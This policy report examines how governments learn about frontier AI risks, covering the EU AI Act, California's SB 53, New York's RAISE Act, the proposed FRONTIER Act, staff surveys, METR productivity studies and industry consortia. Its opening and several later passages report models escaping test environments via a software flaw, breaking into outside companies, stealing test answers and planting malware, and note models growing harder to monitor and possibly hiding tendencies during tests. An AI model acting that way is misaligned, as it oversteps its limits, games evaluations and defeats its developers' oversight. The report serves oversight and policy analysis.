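In July and August 2026, three developers disclosed security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. After this announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test to the internet. The models had stolen data from one company and planted malware in another. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards.

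Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. They were arguing for a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check developers' safety, so they had a reason to stress this. Like Holz, they overstate it a little in OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face had detected that break-in itself. Their argument is much stronger for Anthropic's incidents, which nobody detected at the time. A victim that later found the malware would have had evidence of a hacker, but only Anthropic's records could have connected it to a test of Claude.

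The incidents are good evidence of capability. OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems, so nobody can attribute their success to an easy exercise. But the incidents don't show how often a model would succeed, and there may be others that nobody has found or reported.

OpenAI might not have been able to keep its incident quiet for long, because the victim was already investigating. Anthropic probably could have kept quiet, but once OpenAI had spoken, people were bound to ask whether its rivals had similar incidents, and their silence would have begun to look suspicious. This resembles the unravelling that Milgrom described, but it started with an accident at one company and continued only because others went back and searched their records.

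In its next system card, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its records had contained evidence of the break-ins for months, but readers could not have learned this from its earlier system cards.

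## What the law makes developers report

Anthropic told the public about its break-ins voluntarily. Whether a law would have required it to tell a government depends on how that law defines an incident and when the deadline starts to run. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already impose duties of this kind on the leading developers. New York has passed a third law, and a bill called the FRONTIER Act is before the US Congress.

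All of these require less than some researchers wanted. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including their design, data and computing power. Developers would also report safety test results, dangerous capabilities and incidents, including near misses, to independent experts and other developers as well as governments. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part even without penalties. Kolt and colleagues admitted that it is hard to separate safety information from commercial secrets, since a better alignment method may be both. They also wanted the government bodies that receive reports to have the technical skill to understand them and the authority to act on them.

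### What the EU requires

The AI Act's basic duties apply to every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must keep technical documentation, including details of how they developed the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to its guidance, the Commission can also add other models to this group, based on criteria such as capability evaluations or the number of users.

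A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends. Officials learn from it that a large model is coming, but little about what the model can do.

Governments learn more from the model report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 turns these duties into specific steps. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to comply in some other way.

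Signatories normally have to give the AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the market. In it, they describe the model's design, capabilities and tendencies, explain why they consider the risks acceptable, and state what would undermine that judgment. They also include their evaluations and results, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and any reports from outside evaluators. The samples could be especially useful. If they show that an agent failed because a tool crashed, for example, officials have a reason to distrust the low score.

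Because the report is due at release, a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never need one.

The Code's deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

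The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to a model and its source code. It can also order developers to fix problems or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information. But the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

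By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

Officials also had to ask about the summer's break-ins after the fact. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

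The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had admitted in Astra's system card that this was true of Astra.

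*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission had not announced any evaluation, forced withdrawal or fine under these powers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the strongest duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, but the models broke out during the companies' own tests.

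### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of the important duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

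Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce these risks. With each new model they must also publish a transparency report, which summarises their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, so a company that already published detailed cards had little to change. The law sets no minimum tests, but it requires each large developer to follow its own framework and makes it illegal to materially mislead people about catastrophic risk.

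The duty to follow a framework gives developers a reason to keep its wording as vague as Stelling and colleagues found it, because vague commitments are hard to break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and disputed the group's interpretation of the framework.

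The law also covers models that stay inside the company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. Officials could learn about a model like Model 2 this way, but how much they learn depends on how thoroughly the developer assessed it. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Late amendments made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

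A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model and theft of its trained parameters count as such incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

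Anthropic's break-ins probably fell outside this definition, because they injured no one, as far as is known, and the models reached the internet through a contractor's mistake. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its models exploited a software flaw to escape, but a lawyer could argue that they did not deceive OpenAI. Even a wider definition would not have made Anthropic report its incidents sooner, because the deadline runs from discovery and nobody discovered them for months. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies incidents, but the developer decides how thoroughly to search for them.

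#### Who can report a developer

Employees may know about a test that their company ran and left out of its reports. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on any investigation.

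These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a surprising skill while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments also removed protections for contractors, who sometimes run the tests. The EU's AI Office has a whistleblower tool, which Mätzler lists alongside channels for public complaints and for companies that build on other developers' models.

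The public can't easily tell whether California's confidential channels work. The state's public records law doesn't cover incident reports, summaries of internal risk or whistleblowers' reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. A low number of incidents could mean that models were safe, that few events met the definition or that developers missed some.

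### New York and the bill in Congress

In October 2025, while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, MultiState (2025) described it as similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that made the two laws more alike. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law was due to take effect in January 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

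Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

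The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53, including the framework, the transparency report and the summaries of risk from internal use. But it counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. That would probably have covered the summer's break-ins, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". After the OpenAI incident, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

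The bill's main innovation is to require outside checks. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years would need an annual independent audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. This would include some companies that spend heavily but earn too little to count as large under California law. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models in internal use. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first.

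| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; two stricter tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
| Content | Notice of a large model, model report, serious incidents | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal risk, critical incidents | Similar to SB 53, plus audits and verifiers' assessments |
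| Timing | Notice within two weeks; model report by release | Transparency report by release; internal summaries about every three months | Similar to SB 53; audits yearly and assessments at least every six months |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Recipient | AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services for confidential reports | The public; Commerce Department for confidential reports |
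| May the recipient test the claim? | Yes, with access to the model | The law gives it no such power | It can order a licensed verifier to check |
| Maximum fine for reporting failures | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

The federal bill would also stop states from enforcing many of their own rules on the same subjects, probably including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its sponsors want a "uniform national standard", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill contains no protection for whistleblowers. California's whistleblower protection might survive, because it covers disclosure by employees, while the bill's list of displaced subjects covers disclosure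 by developers. Courts might have to decide.

### Does a legal duty make the reports more reliable?

Critics object that requiring a report does not necessarily improve the tests behind it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results itself.

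Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even an honest and competent tester can't establish that a model lacks a dangerous tendency by watching what it does, because a model that hides the tendency during a test leaves the same record as a model without it. They rated SB 53 worse than the EU's Article 55 because checking claims under SB 53 would require a kind of access that outside testers don't generally have. SB 53 has its own penalties, contrary to their claim that it dropped the civil penalties in an earlier bill, but it does lack the outside checks. One version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law omits them.

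Defenders of mandatory reporting can reply that a developer risks more by lying to a regulator than by publishing a flattering system card. How much more depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Suppose that admitting to a dangerous capability would delay a release and cost a developer $100 million. In California, lying would still be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught and receive a single $1 million fine. If the developer's turnover is $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, and lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of a full fine exceeds one in six. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million. These sums exclude damage to the company's reputation, which could matter more than the fine.

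Whistleblowers make it more likely that a developer will be caught breaking the rules, and they are most useful against deliberate concealment. If a developer ran a test, disliked the result and left it out, several employees probably know. If one of them told officials, the officials could ask for that specific result, which is much easier than discovering the model's skill themselves.

Neither fines nor whistleblowers do much about a developer that tests too little and believes its own results. SB 53 exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exemption and penalises a false statement in a transparency report only if the developer made it knowingly. These protections are sensible because a developer might otherwise avoid saying anything definite, but they also allow the kind of error that Behn and colleagues found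 at German banks.

To catch an honest error, someone has to repeat the test or examine how the developer ran it. The EU can already do this if it has enough skilled staff. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to verifiers that the developers choose and pay, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The bill would forbid developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work, but a similar threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. A more promising provision would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles the unannounced second readings in the Gujarat experiment, especially if the department sends a different verifier.

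## Surveys, interviews and forecasts

Before a model is finished or an accident happens, a government can send companies a questionnaire, interview their researchers, or ask experts what they expect AI to do next. The answers can reveal things that no test would show, such as plans for a model that doesn't exist yet. But they are limited by what respondents know and are willing to tell, and people are surprisingly bad at judging how much AI helps them.

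### The compulsory survey of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to demand information from companies building or planning to build "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly trained models that are good at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health, or could easily be modified to be. The department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand records and sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support national defence. Officials argued that makers of military equipment and security software increasingly used AI, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how an enemy might misuse them.

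On 26 January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed, in the Federal Register (2024), making the reporting regular. A company would have to notify the department if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted, or planned to do so within six months. The same would apply to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second.

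A cluster at that limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Real training runs are slower, but a company could still start and finish one between two quarterly reports, so it mattered that the rule covered plans as well as past activity.

Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer and seven more for any follow-up. The questions had to cover training plans, the security of the trained parameters and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Officials particularly wanted to know whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself.

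The rule would have given officials early notice of large training runs, but they would still have relied on the developers' own tests for evidence about capabilities. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the order did not require any testing. If a researcher noticed a dangerous skill outside a formal safety test, the company would not have had to tell the government.

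The public learned almost nothing from the survey. The Defense Production Act prohibits publication of the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The proposed rule, which came out more than seven months after the survey, doesn't describe any of the answers. It estimates that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. It cites a public tracker by the research group Epoch AI to support its statement that virtually no model in use had reached 10²⁶ operations. Officials may have known much more than they could publish.

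According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule was still a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the quarterly reports had begun. So there is no public record of whether companies' answers matched what their models later did.

### Asking the people who build the models

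Wasil and colleagues wanted a government agency to interview researchers at the three to five leading developers regularly, perhaps every month. Officials would ask about the most impressive things AI could do, the capabilities that most worried the researchers, and how much AI was speeding up their work. They would also ask about their company's safety plans and culture. Inspectors in nuclear power and aviation already conduct similar interviews.

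The main argument for interviews is that researchers are often the first to notice a new skill, sometimes before anyone has designed a test for it. NVIDIA seems to agree. In its safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, the company says that interviews with its engineers reveal "early warning signs of risks" and give a more nuanced picture than its formal evaluations.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found serious concern about safety among staff at leading AI companies. In Britain, AISI paid for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which explored why researchers' predictions differed and how they would test for the relevant capabilities. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) drew on expert interviews about what still prevented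 AI from automating most cognitive work. These studies are useful for deciding what to test, but people who volunteer to talk about safety may be more worried than their colleagues.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including at least seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had left them. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a set protocol. The interviewers promised anonymity, which makes it easier to be frank but prevents readers from checking whether a particular person was in a position to know.

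A company could influence official interviews without telling anyone to lie. If it chose the interviewees, it could send people who were optimistic or who had never worked with its strongest model. Its lawyers could advise staff to answer narrowly and remind them of their confidentiality agreements. Employees who own shares may hold back without being told to, because candid answers could reduce the value of their shares.

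The agency could instead pick names at random from a staff list and interview people without their managers present. But if 40 of a company's 1,000 researchers knew about a surprising capability, ten random interviews would have only about a one in three chance of reaching any of them, and thirty would have about a 70% chance. Choosing people by project would be better, but officials would need to know what the projects are. Notices of large training runs, like those in the Commerce Department's rule, would at least have helped them identify some.

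### Staff surveys and the trials that test them

Developers already ask their own staff how much AI speeds up AI research, which is one of the questions Wasil and colleagues wanted to ask. If AI speeds it up a lot, governments may have less time to prepare than past progress suggests.

The developers' surveys have mostly been small. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes that Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards, and polled 130 on Slack for the Mythos card. In one Anthropic card, heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x, though a few very high answers probably raised the mean. Wunan, writing about the card on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the true effect was smaller. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided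 little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

METR had good reason to be sceptical of developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

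AI tools have improved greatly since METR's first trial, so the slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the data were also consistent with no effect.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Other participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else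 while an AI agent was running. Trials like this will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven of its own technical staff working with a coding agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5x to 13x, but METR treated them as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because doing some tasks in a tenth of the time does not mean creating ten times as much value.

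METR addressed that problem in its February to April 2026 survey by asking 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as their speed. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day is about eight times faster at that task. But she gains very little if the dashboard matters little to her project and she would never have built it without AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

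The table converts the results to a common scale, on which 1 means that AI makes no difference.

| Method | People | Speed with AI, compared with 1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random trial, early 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | 0.84 |
| Random trial, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 1.22 (range 0.92 to 1.61) |
| Same trial | 47 new developers | 1.04 (range 0.92 to 1.18) |
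| Work records, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13, only for tasks done with a coding agent |
| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 (median answer) |

The survey came later than the trials and covered different people, so the gap between 3 and 1.22 doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. But there are other reasons to doubt the high answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

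METR advises companies to ask about value, to use larger samples, and to question managers or productivity researchers instead of individual employees. A government that receives a staff survey could check whether the developer followed this advice. It could also require every developer to use the same questions, since METR's results changed noticeably with the wording.

Even with an accurate figure for coding, officials wouldn't know how fast AI is improving. Kwa, a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much AI helped the company's researchers, and warned that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. The disagreement is partly about bottlenecks. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, can't go any faster, even instant coding could at most double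 the researcher's output.

### Checking the answers against a company's records

In autumn 2026 METR could compare what Anthropic's staff said with other evidence from inside the company. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw internal data on the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

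This is better evidence than a staff survey alone, because METR could check people's impressions against records. But readers can't repeat the check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

METR also saw that a developer's private and public answers can differ. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators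 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was true but left out this doubt, which an official would most have wanted to know about.

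### How expert forecasts have fared

A clear forecast with a date can eventually be scored against what happened, unlike most claims about productivity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events. By mid-2025 four of its questions about AI had answers. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

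The experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the gold medal, the experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95.

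Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have got all four questions wrong, so these shouldn't count as four separate failures. Still, a government that had relied on either group would have expected much slower progress than occurred. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI rapidly taking over AI research, and many readers thought its timeline was far too fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged from METR's findings at Anthropic that progress was several months ahead of that timeline. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks at one company.

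Other forecasts are too vague to score. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack is known to have happened, but this doesn't refute a claim about what AI could enable. The anthrax recipe that AISI extracted from a chatbot doesn't confirm the claim either, since carrying out an attack takes much more than a recipe. A government that wants to learn from such a warning needs to ask what test result, by what date, would show that the warning was right.

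The US Defense Department has looked to AI developers for forecasts. The Intercept quotes contracts that describe AI companies as skilled at forecasting risk and able to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called the claim dubious and pointed to the break-ins during the companies' tests. Those incidents suggest that developers can fail to predict what their own models will do. Developers probably still know more than anyone else about their next models, but they may also hope to sell them to the department.

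Governments can reduce their dependence on any one forecaster by asking a large group to weigh the published evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on about 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. It describes where experts disagree and doesn't recommend policies, so governments with different views can use it as a common starting point.

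The International AI Safety Report can fall behind new developments. Writing of the first full edition ended in early December 2024. OpenAI then announced results for its new o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them before the report came out in January 2025. In October 2025, the team began publishing shorter updates between editions. These help officials keep up with public evidence, but the experts can't assess a model that its developer hasn't told them about.

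## Consortia of government and industry

The International AI Safety Report can cover developers' findings only after the developers publish them. A government can learn more, and sooner, by joining developers in a standing group where officials and company researchers work on problems together.

The main attraction of a consortium is that it can make developers' results comparable. If two developers report that their models give "limited" help with biological weapons, officials can't compare the claims unless the developers used similar tests and meant the same thing by "limited". Members of a consortium can agree on methods and definitions before anyone writes a report. A developer can also raise a worrying result with the group while still unsure what it means.

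### The US consortium

NIST launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members. NIST (2024) listed Anthropic, Amazon and Apple among them, along with Bank of America, the testing group Apollo Research and an institute belonging to the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. MeriTalk also names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members.

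All members sign the same contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A CRADA allows a federal agency to share staff, equipment and data with outside partners but not to pay them, so each member needs its own reason to take part.

The members worked on five subjects, including capability evaluations and red-teaming. They first met in person in December 2024, where they presented a template for voluntary reports on risk management, lessons about testing for chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. FedScoop complained in May 2026, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, that NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The complaint is a little harsh, since NIST did publish an account of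 the December meeting, but that account lists topics and gives no results for any model.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to include innovation and the adoption of American AI. It planned six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation methods and standard templates for documentation. One, on chemical and biological security, restarts a group from the original consortium. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from late July, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

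The new membership terms state that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. Officials can therefore learn from the consortium how to test a model, but they have to find out elsewhere what a particular model can do. The terms also limit members' public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph and require members to send NIST any opinion article for clearance. A member that thought a task group had chosen weak tests would find it hard to say so in public.

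### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the industry founded in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six member firms were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

In March 2025 the six developers signed an agreement to share information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or developing weapons. If one developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, the others can check whether their own models have it too.

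Governments are not party to this exchange. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a developer may brief an agency on a new capability or on early test results, but these briefings are voluntary and often informal, and the two sides decide together what is useful to share.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared the information their agreement covers. Its first examples were security flaws and collections of "jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards. Companies probably find these easier to share than information about capabilities. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on others, so everyone gains from a warning, whereas a developer that describes a new capability reveals to rivals how far ahead it is. The full text of the agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check what members exchange or whether anyone enforces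 the agreement.

The break-ins of summer 2026 showed one limit of the arrangement, which is that members can't share what they haven't noticed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all members, and the agreement was more than a year old, but Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only after OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI may also have warned the others privately.

The Forum has been more open about methods. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, it describes three ways to judge whether a model is dangerous:

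- A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer infers that it is safe too.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as practical laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation has people attempt a harmless version of much of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much it helps them.

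This vocabulary helps officials judge how strong a developer's evidence is. A relative assessment takes little work, but it is reliable only if the earlier judgment was right and the tests can still tell models apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions, which every model now answers, and 10 hard ones. Two models that score 92 and 95 look almost equal, but the second has answered five hard questions and the first only two.

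### Partnerships between two parties

A government can also make an agreement with a single company. The US institute signed its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covering joint research and access to models for testing. In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a research agreement. The company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two would publish joint work. The research includes how to monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help testers notice when a model is doing badly on purpose. AISI's researchers gain experience with systems that outsiders rarely see, although the company decides what to share.

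Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to companies and governments, signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the US center in February 2025. The agreement produced DualChem, a test that Scale published in October 2026. It has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful aims.

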